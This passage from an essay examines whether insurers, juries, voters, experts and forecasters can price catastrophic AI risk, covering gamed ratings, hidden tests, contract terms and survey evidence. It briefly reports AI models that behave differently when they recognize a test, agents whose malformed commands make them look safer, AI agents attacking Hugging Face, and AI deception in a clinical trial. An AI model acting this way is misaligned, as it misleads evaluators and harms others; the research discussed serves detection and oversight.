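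Credit ratings show how certificates can fail when a lot of money depends on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. The banks knew a good deal about the agencies' models and could change the mix of loans until a security just qualified for the grade they wanted. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The ratings failed partly because of this gaming and partly because the agencies had relied on data from years of rising house prices, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

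*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) isolates the effect of a pass mark more clearly by comparing individual loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Lenders could more easily sell the loans above 620 to investors. Those loans should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, apparently because lenders had checked the borrowers less carefully. The score measured risk reasonably well until lenders could pass on the risk of any loan that reached 620.

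### When the insurer's own money is at stake

Insurers have a better reason than rating agencies to care whether a measure is accurate. An agency that gave a bad security a good grade still collected its fee, but an insurer that accepts a bad risk has to pay the claims. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurance can therefore reduce developers' incentive to exaggerate their safety or understate their risks. In the example with the $2 billion hazard, an insurer that was being fooled would lose $20 million a year on average, so it would be willing to pay $5 million for a test that reliably exposed the hazard.

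That incentive is weaker for rare losses. An insurer that ignores a 1% annual risk has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a claim. Meanwhile, it will look more profitable than a careful competitor that pays for inspections, and its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before the loss arrives. One-year policies can also weaken the incentive. If a flaw takes several years to cause harm, the insurer that failed to notice it may no longer be covering the developer.

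A policy limit weakens the insurer's interest in both accurate tests and safeguards against the worst disasters. With a $500 million limit, an insurer that discovered a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster and refused the business would save at most $500,000 a year in expected claims. It would therefore not pay $3 million a year for a test that revealed the danger.

Competition makes the problem worse. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, and even encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Insurers can also underprice by accident. Suppose a developer's true expected loss is $20 million a year, and three insurers estimate it. Their estimates are right on average, with a typical error of $5 million. If the developer always chooses the cheapest insurer, the winning estimate will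 average about $15.8 million. This is regressional Goodhart again, because choosing the lowest price tends to select an insurer that has underestimated the risk. Experienced insurers raise their quotes to allow for this, but to do so they need to know roughly how large their errors are.

### Making the measures harder to game

Prasad and colleagues' experiment shows the value of a hidden test. On the task scored by accuracy, attempts classified as cheating typically did 25 percentage points worse on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with a difference of only half a point for other attempts. Part of that gap arises because the judges saw the hidden scores when deciding which attempts were cheating. Still, an insurer that used only the hidden score would not have rewarded the cheating.

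Keeping a test hidden takes continual work, because developers can learn from each round of results. Replacing some questions helps, but it makes scores harder to compare from year to year. METR (2026) updated its tests by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, bringing the total to 228. Some old tasks were confusing or easy to cheat on, and others had scoring errors.

A system can recognize that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test, so keeping tests secret is not enough. The insurer could compare test results with a sample of the system's work for real customers, if privacy rules allow it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another approach. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real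 users. This requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer could make a condition of cover.

*Random checks* can work even if they miss many cheats. In the hazard example, suppose the insurer withdraws the $20 million discount whenever a check finds the hazard. Removing the hazard is then better for the developer only if checks catch more than 45% of cheats. If the contract adds a $60 million penalty, catching slightly more than 11% is enough. The penalty must be an amount the developer can pay and a court will enforce.

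*Contract terms* can block some tricks. Chen considers an AI agent that often produces badly formatted commands, which the insurer's software cannot evaluate. In one set of trials, about 36% of a model's commands failed this way. If the contract treats each failure as a safe action and charges nothing, an unreliable agent can look safer than a reliable one. Charging a fee for every failure reverses that incentive. Chen also designs penalties that make it unprofitable to insure one model and secretly use another. But Chen stresses that a contract that resists gaming by the operator can still cover an unsafe system.

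*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes updating the premium while an agent works. If the estimated risk triples during a session, so does the premium. A customer could avoid the increase by stopping the agent just before a dangerous action and restarting it at the original price, so a proposed clause would charge the higher rate for that action. Live monitoring gives the insurer more recent information than an annual test, but the estimate still depends on which actions the insurer has learned to treat as dangerous.

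*Independent verifiers* can help if they are independent in practice. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could remove nonpublic information from their report. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. A verifier that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful even if it is unpaid. An insurer could reduce this problem by choosing the verifier itself and making access a condition of the policy.

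*Deductibles*, which leave the first part of a loss with the customer, give the developer a reason to reduce the hazard itself and not just pass the test. But the deductible in the example would have to be very large. If the developer bears a share *s* of the loss, passing the test without removing the hazard saves it $20 million × (1 − *s*) in premiums and costs $1 million. Removing the hazard leaves it $10 million better off whatever the value of *s*, counting the losses it avoids, so it prefers to do that only if *s* is above 45%, which means a deductible of more than $900 million. A smaller company could not pay that much, so the deductible would lose much of its effect on the developers most likely to be judgment-proof.

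Requiring developers to report incidents would give insurers better data, but only if developers expected to lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Suppose reporting a near miss raises a developer's premium by $2 million, and a hidden near miss has a 20% chance of coming to light. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $10 million to make reporting cheaper. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

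Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a separate, voluntary database of anonymous reports, modeled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Pilots and controllers are more willing to admit mistakes when their reports will not be used against them. Anonymous reports would help insurers estimate the risk for the whole industry without giving developers a reason to stay silent. But because the reports would be anonymous, an insurer could not use them to decide which developer should pay more.

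## Whether ordinary people can judge these probabilities

If developers can manipulate safety tests and incident reports, a court or legislature may prefer to ask people who gain nothing from a low premium. Several schemes for charging AI developers rely on such people. Under Weil's proposal, jurors would estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Soares's apocalypse insurance assumes citizens can name a payment for which they would accept a small risk of death. Voters would also influence any levy on developers, or the multiplier in Hanson's formula, through the legislators they elect.

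People would do three different things under these schemes. The first is estimating a probability, which has a right answer even if nobody knows it. The second is valuing a loss, which depends partly on facts, such as how many people would die, and partly on how much one cares about those people. The third is consenting to a risk, which is a decision, and a person who is bad at estimating the chance of extinction may still be entitled to refuse the risk.

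### The same risk in percentages and in odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate fell between the skilled forecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so the graduates seemed roughly in line with people who had studied the question.

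The institute then asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the median estimate for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, which was 600,000 times lower than before.

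A charge based on these answers would be meaningless. If humanity is valued at 20 years of world output and the cost is spread over 77 years, the industry would owe about $520 billion a year at a probability of 2% and less than $900,000 a year at a probability of 1 in 30 million.

The survey introduced the odds format and the examples together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from using odds. The lightning and president examples may have led respondents to think a suitable answer was in the millions. A better experiment would show both groups the same examples, with lightning written as 0.0003% for those answering in percentages. It would also test a list of more common risks, such as dying in a car accident.

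Percentages can mislead too. People mostly use them for events with a chance between 5% and 95%, and someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone expressing the same sense of risk in both formats would therefore give a lower probability when using odds, though this alone is unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference.

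Another question in the institute's research gives a rough check on these answers. The public's median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. If the annual risk were constant and humanity had an even chance of lasting until then, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 11%. That is about twice the graduates' percentage answer and 1.6 million times their answer in odds. The percentages therefore fit better with the predicted date, but this does not make them accurate. People may have chosen 2500 because it is a round number that sounds far away.

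AI researchers also show this kind of inconsistency. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave different answers depending on whether they were asked for the year by which an event had a given probability or the probability that it would happen by a given year. The survey team averaged the two sets of answers. Averaging would not help much here, because the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1%, while the geometric average is about 1 in 39,000.

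### What polls measure

Opinion polls usually report the share of people who think extinction is likely, rather than the probability people assign to it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct. If "probably" means a chance above 50%, the average probability in that sample could be anywhere from about 14% to 64%, which is too wide a range for an insurer to set a premium.

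The results also depend on how the question is asked. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey by Yahoo News and YouGov in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is almost twice The Argument's figure, although the survey took place months earlier. "Destroy humanity" may sound less final than "go extinct", and "somewhat likely" is an easy option for people who are unsure.

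Milder wording gets still more agreement. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 63% saw at least a "moderate" risk, including 17% who considered the destruction of humanity "almost certain". Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", though a person could reasonably be concerned about a 1% chance.

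Far fewer people mention AI when nobody prompts them. Rethink Priorities cites surveys that asked people to write their own list of possible causes of extinction. About 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI.

The polls had different samples and dates, so none of these comparisons is an experiment. The two from September 2026 followed a series of public warnings by people in the AI industry, which probably raised the numbers. YouGov has repeatedly asked, in similar wording, whether people are concerned that AI will end the human race. It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned in 2023, and YouGov (2025) reports 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The sampling error is about four points, so much of the rise between March and June could be chance.

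Concern also differs by political affiliation, which the national average doesn't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives face the same risk of extinction, but a levy based on public concern could change with an election, and a jury's verdict could depend on the county where the trial was held.

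Some answers are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo News and YouGov survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have said that both were likely. Both can be true, because people can lose control of something less intelligent than themselves, but the overlap suggests that many respondents were reacting to each statement separately.

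Some questions also include a condition. Half of Americans told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who agreed might still expect developers to use proper safeguards. An underwriter needs the probability of harm given the safeguards a particular developer actually has.

### What an hour of argument can do

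Jurors would hear much more about AI than people answering a poll. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some idea of how an hour of discussion affects people's estimates. The event, at Harvard, began with a 13-minute talk by Soares on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

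Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. They also became more confident. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Jurors would probably resemble the first group more than the experts.

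This was a small audience that had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a trial, the developer would have its own expert, and the order and balance of the arguments could matter. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people who more often lowered their estimates when they saw counterarguments, and raised them by 1.3% on average when they did not. Their answers also depended on whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons.

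A shift from 50% to 62% would raise a premium by only about a quarter, which is tiny compared with the difference between percentages and odds. But the Harvard survey could not have detected the errors that matter most in Weil's scheme, because its lowest answer was "under 5%". Someone who thought the risk was 1 in 25 would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1 in a million. A juror deciding whether one AI system created a 1 in a million chance of extinction would need to distinguish between probabilities that are all under 5%.

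### Buying insurance against rare losses

Survey answers have no financial consequences, so economists have also studied what people do when money is at stake. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had laboratory participants bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, the bids split into two groups. Many people bid nothing, as if the chance were zero, while others bid several times the expected loss.

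This split would make it hard to set a levy by vote. Suppose the expected loss is $1 per person, and everyone would pay either nothing or $5. The median voter wants no levy if 51% would pay nothing, but wants $5, five times the expected loss, if 49% would. Averaging the answers gives about $2.50 in either case, an amount nobody chose and 2.5 times the expected loss.

In 1977, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues reported experiments in which more people bought insurance against small, fairly likely losses than against large, unlikely ones, even though the expected loss was the same. Economists would expect the opposite from people trying to avoid ruin. A plausible explanation is that people ignore a danger once its probability falls below some threshold.

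Ignoring small risks can be sensible in everyday life. A homeowner with a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $5 a year, which may not justify spending an afternoon comparing policies. Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly have used the effort of comparing policies to explain why people fail to insure against disasters. This reason applies less to jurors, who would spend days studying one risk at public expense.

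Even people who pay attention struggle to tell very small probabilities apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to judge the safety of a chemical plant. Different groups read that the chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million, but they judged the plant about equally safe. People distinguished the risks better after reading detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers.

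When a jury calculates punitive damages, a difference in probability that feels negligible could change the award by billions of dollars. If humanity is valued at $2 quadrillion, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction adds $200 million to the award, a 1 in a million chance adds $2 billion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance adds $20 billion. Comparisons might help jurors understand these probabilities, but the lightning example shows that the choice of comparisons could also determine their answer.

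### How juries put a price on harm

Jurors also have to put a dollar amount on harm. Cass Sunstein, Kahneman and David Schkade tested this with 899 jury-eligible Texans in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1998). They read about people injured by companies. Some rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, others rated how severely the company should be punished, and others set punitive damages in dollars.

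People of different incomes, ages and races largely agreed about which companies had behaved worst and deserved the most punishment. But their dollar awards varied erratically, even for the same case. The rating scales had a labeled top and bottom, while the dollar scale had no upper limit and nothing to show whether $1 million was a mild or severe penalty.

Discussion did not solve the problem. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had about 3,000 people deliberate in more than 500 six-person mock juries. The juries typically awarded more than their median member had favored before the discussion. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the largest amount any member had initially favored.

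A lawyer's request can also supply the missing reference point. In experiments by Reid Hastie, Schkade and John Payne, the median award was about $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer suggested $15 million to $50 million, and about $50 million when the lawyer suggested $50 million to $150 million. A lawyer in an AI case could truthfully mention a loss of $82 quadrillion, and that figure could become the reference point.

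People may also give too little weight to the number of victims. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may judge human deaths differently, but a jury that valued a disaster killing a million people about the same as one killing eight billion would be wrong by a factor of about 8,000.

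The economist Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) tested how mock jurors respond when a company has estimated a risk itself. The jurors considered carmakers that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish a company more if it had compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. They awarded even more if the company had put a higher value on each life, although that company had given more weight to safety.

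This could discourage the risk assessments that Weil's scheme needs. Suppose one developer calculates that its system has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, decides that the benefits justify the risk and releases the system. Another releases an equally dangerous system without doing the calculation. The first developer has documents that would look terrible in court, so a lawyer might advise developers not to do such calculations.

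Two facts weaken these experiments as evidence. Participants usually read a short summary or watched a brief presentation, whereas real jurors sit through a long trial. Exxon also paid for some of the research while it was fighting a multibillion-dollar punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Because of that funding, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on the research when it decided Exxon's case in 2008.

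Evidence from real courts is also more favorable to juries. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues examined thousands of trials in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (2002) and found that juries and judges awarded punitive damages at similar rates and in similar proportion to compensation. The comparison is imperfect because judges and juries hear different kinds of cases, and Viscusi has disputed the result. Even if the result is right, judges and juries might be equally erratic when asked to price an extinction that did not happen.

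Sunstein and colleagues suggested that jurors could rate how severely a defendant deserves punishment, a judgment on which people tend to agree, and a formula could convert the rating into dollars. But Weil wants the award to equal the expected harm, and a developer's behavior could be outrageous without being very dangerous. Deceiving patients in a clinical trial would probably anger jurors more than a quiet failure to secure a model that terrorists could steal.

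### Trout's objection and Weil's answer

Trout expects courts to do badly at estimating how closely an injury is related to an uninsurable risk. He thinks their estimates will be "ad hoc", vary widely and fail to use all the available information. One jury might treat an AI system's deception in a clinical trial as strong evidence of catastrophic danger, while another might treat it as an ordinary software fault. Neither jury would know everything that developers and outside researchers knew. Trout would survey experts instead.

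Weil comes closest to answering this question in his AXRP interview, when the host, Daniel Filan, asks whether juries might simply do what feels right. Weil points out that juries already hear from experts and then put a price on pain and suffering, which has no objective measure. He expects each side in an AI case to call its own experts. These experts would argue about one system and what its developer should have known, which is a narrower question than whether AI will destroy the world. He also argues that juries can be imprecise as long as their errors do not lean in one direction.

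That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because awards that are equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high are far too high on average. If the right award is $2 billion, such juries would award either $200 million or $20 billion, for an average of $10.1 billion, about five times the right amount. Bankruptcy would reduce the average amount paid, but the reduction would depend on the developer's wealth, not on the danger.

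Hindsight also biases people's estimates. Weil would have jurors estimate the risk as it looked before the accident. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether people can do this, using the case of a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who considered the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it. Instructing people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

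A near miss might have a weaker effect than a flood, because the catastrophe has not happened. But hindsight and group discussion would tend to raise awards, while the tendency to dismiss small probabilities would lower them. These errors are unlikely to cancel out.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value for the uninsurable risk. He expects expert testimony to keep jurors' estimates within the range a reasonable person could reach. A judge can also overturn an award if no reasonable jury could have reached it. These safeguards work well if experts roughly agree. But if one credible expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in 10 million, a judge would have little basis for rejecting anything in between, and the award could vary by a factor of 1,000.

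The average of many people's estimates can be accurate even when most individual estimates are poor. In 1907, Francis Galton reported on 787 people who had guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the true weight of 1,198. The guessers could all see the ox, many knew something about cattle, and some guessed too high while others guessed too low.

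But jurors would all have heard the same testimony, and averaging does little about errors that people share, as with the language model's five invented experts. Even with a million graduates, the Forecasting Research Institute might still have found a huge difference between estimates given as percentages and as odds. A court could reduce the damage by having jurors write down their estimates separately, in both formats, before any discussion. If a juror's two answers differed greatly, the court would at least know that neither was reliable.

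### Who may accept the risk

The case for involving the public is stronger when the decision is whether to accept a risk. Experts may know more about the chance that an AI system kills everyone, but they have no special authority to decide how much other people should value their own lives. Similarly, a surgeon can estimate the danger of an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it.

Polls give clearer evidence about these preferences than about probabilities. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The same poll found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The level of support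 depends on the options offered, but in both polls more people favored caution than carrying on as before.

The Argument's poll is a reason to doubt how strongly people hold these views. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. Some of them may believe politicians can do nothing about the risk. Others may never have thought about the question and might answer differently next month. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, argues that voters treat the danger as theoretical because they don't yet see its effects in their own lives.

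Apocalypse insurance would also require a dollar amount, and people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies of this gap in 2002 and found that the amount demanded averaged about seven times the amount offered. If a life is valued at $1.4 million, based on what people would pay for safety, a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death would be priced at about $70 per person. If people demanded seven times as much to accept that risk, the worldwide bill would rise from about $570 billion a year to $4 trillion.

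Both amounts are valid. The lower one is appropriate if people have to buy their safety from developers, and the higher one if developers have to buy permission from the people they endanger. Soares's argument depends on people having a right not to be exposed to the risk, which favors the higher amount. Whether they have that right is a moral and political question that surveys of willingness to pay can't settle.

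Consent also has to be informed, so the problems with estimating probabilities apply here too. Someone might accept $70 when the annual risk is given as 0.005% but refuse it when the same risk is given as 1 in 20,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends showing the same risk in several formats. This would help people understand an estimate once they had one, but they would still need to trust whoever supplied it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

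A vote avoids the need for everyone to agree on a payment, but it lets a majority accept a risk on behalf of people who refused it. Extinction would also affect people who have no vote. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if every US voter accepted a levy, most of the people at risk would have had no say.

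## Whether experts, forecasters and underwriters do better

Experts know more about AI than jurors do, and professional forecasters have more practice with probabilities. Members of both groups have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but they disagree by a factor of eight about extinction this century and by much more about the next few years. An insurer or government would have to decide whom to believe and find a way to keep the experts and forecasters honest once developers' costs depended on their estimates.

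### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier contests, which mostly covered political and economic questions a year or two ahead. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts.

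Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

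The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give the median estimates for catastrophe and extinction from AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
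| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The yearly charges of $100 billion and $780 billion for apocalypse insurance were calculated from the estimates for 2100 by assuming that the danger was the same every year, which neither group believed. If humanity is valued at $2 quadrillion, the superforecasters' estimate for the years to 2030 implies a charge of about $250 million a year, and the experts' estimate implies $50 billion. The two groups differ by a factor of 200 over the period that an insurer would have to price first. After 2050, they differ only by a factor of about five, with charges of about $140 billion a year for the superforecasters' estimate and $760 billion for the experts'.

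The experts' 3% comes from 29 people, who may not be typical of AI researchers. Readers of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

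The superforecasters' low estimates partly reflected doubt that very advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. All the tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce a consensus. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme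 forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The format may also have contributed to the disagreement. Some participants complained about exchanging written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous strangers and waiting a week for replies. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, so some of the disagreement probably came from a general outlook that better arguments about AI would not have changed.

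### Why the two sides stayed apart

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 skeptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and talking on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

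The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement.

Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically important thinking tasks by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probability was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the skeptics.

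The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species when humans arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates altogether because of this same choice between reference classes. In the study, skilled forecasters still disagreed about that choice after 80 hours of work.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of its 22.7 percentage points.

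### What accuracy on short-term questions shows

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first to be resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On four measures of it, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

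Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, which weakens the case for trusting the experts about extinction. Both groups expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend line either.

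People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The scores so far therefore give an insurer almost no basis for choosing between the two groups' long-term estimates, though one group's may still be better.

Better scores might not help much either, because the two sides make similar short-term predictions. Suppose an insurer gives equal weight to the concerned group's 20% and the skeptics' 0.12%, for a combined risk estimate of about 10.1%. If something then happens that the concerned group had given a 60% chance and the skeptics 50%, the insurer should raise the concerned group's weight to about 55%, which raises the estimate to 11%. Settling the dispute would take many such events, and each would have to add new information. Even then, the insurer would be assuming that the group that better understood AI in 2030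 was also right about AI in 2100.

The longest test of political forecasters gives some reason to think that a good short-term record on a subject is some evidence of accuracy decades ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster, as forecasts looked further ahead, on the subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage.

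But the researchers chose changes that happen slowly, have known causes and are neither very common nor very rare, occurring in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Those features made the questions a fair test, and human extinction has none of them. The researchers also warn that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

Tetlock and colleagues describe a further trap for anyone who wants to turn a long-term forecast into a yearly premium. If the chance of an event is *f* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

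1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 1% yearly risk compounds to 63.4% over a century. People often adjust too little for the length of time, and someone who thinks "about 1%" may give that answer for both a year and a century. A 1% risk over a century is only about 0.01% a year, so an insurer that asked about the century would charge about a hundredth as much as one that asked about the year. Insurers should ask about several periods and check that the answers are consistent.

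### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Individuals within each of these four groups of experts disagreed widely, but the groups' forecasts were mostly similar, so an insurer would gain little by surveying economists instead of computer scientists.

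The panel's most recent forecasts of catastrophe come from May and June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
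|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine these into one estimate, an insurer would need the probability of each scenario. In 2025, the panel was asked what share of its members would say in 2030 that a similar rapid scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first wrongly reported as a 23% chance of the scenario. An predicted share doesn't show how likely an expert thinks the scenario is, since an expert who was 51% sure that the share would be 30% and one who was 99% sure would both have answered 30%. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out. The mistake matters here because Trout's proposed fee relies on a survey that collects both probabilities and predicted shares.

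The experts' forecasts may be more useful for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, so the two groups nearly agree here, though they usually don't. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, or 3% a year. But insurers can infer little about the size of the loss from the forecast, because 50 deaths valued at $10 million each come to $500 million, which is 1/200 of the $100 billion damage threshold.

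The range is narrower still for losses with historical data. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The experts expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The higher estimate is about 50% above the lower one, whereas the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 differs more than twelvefold between the scenarios.

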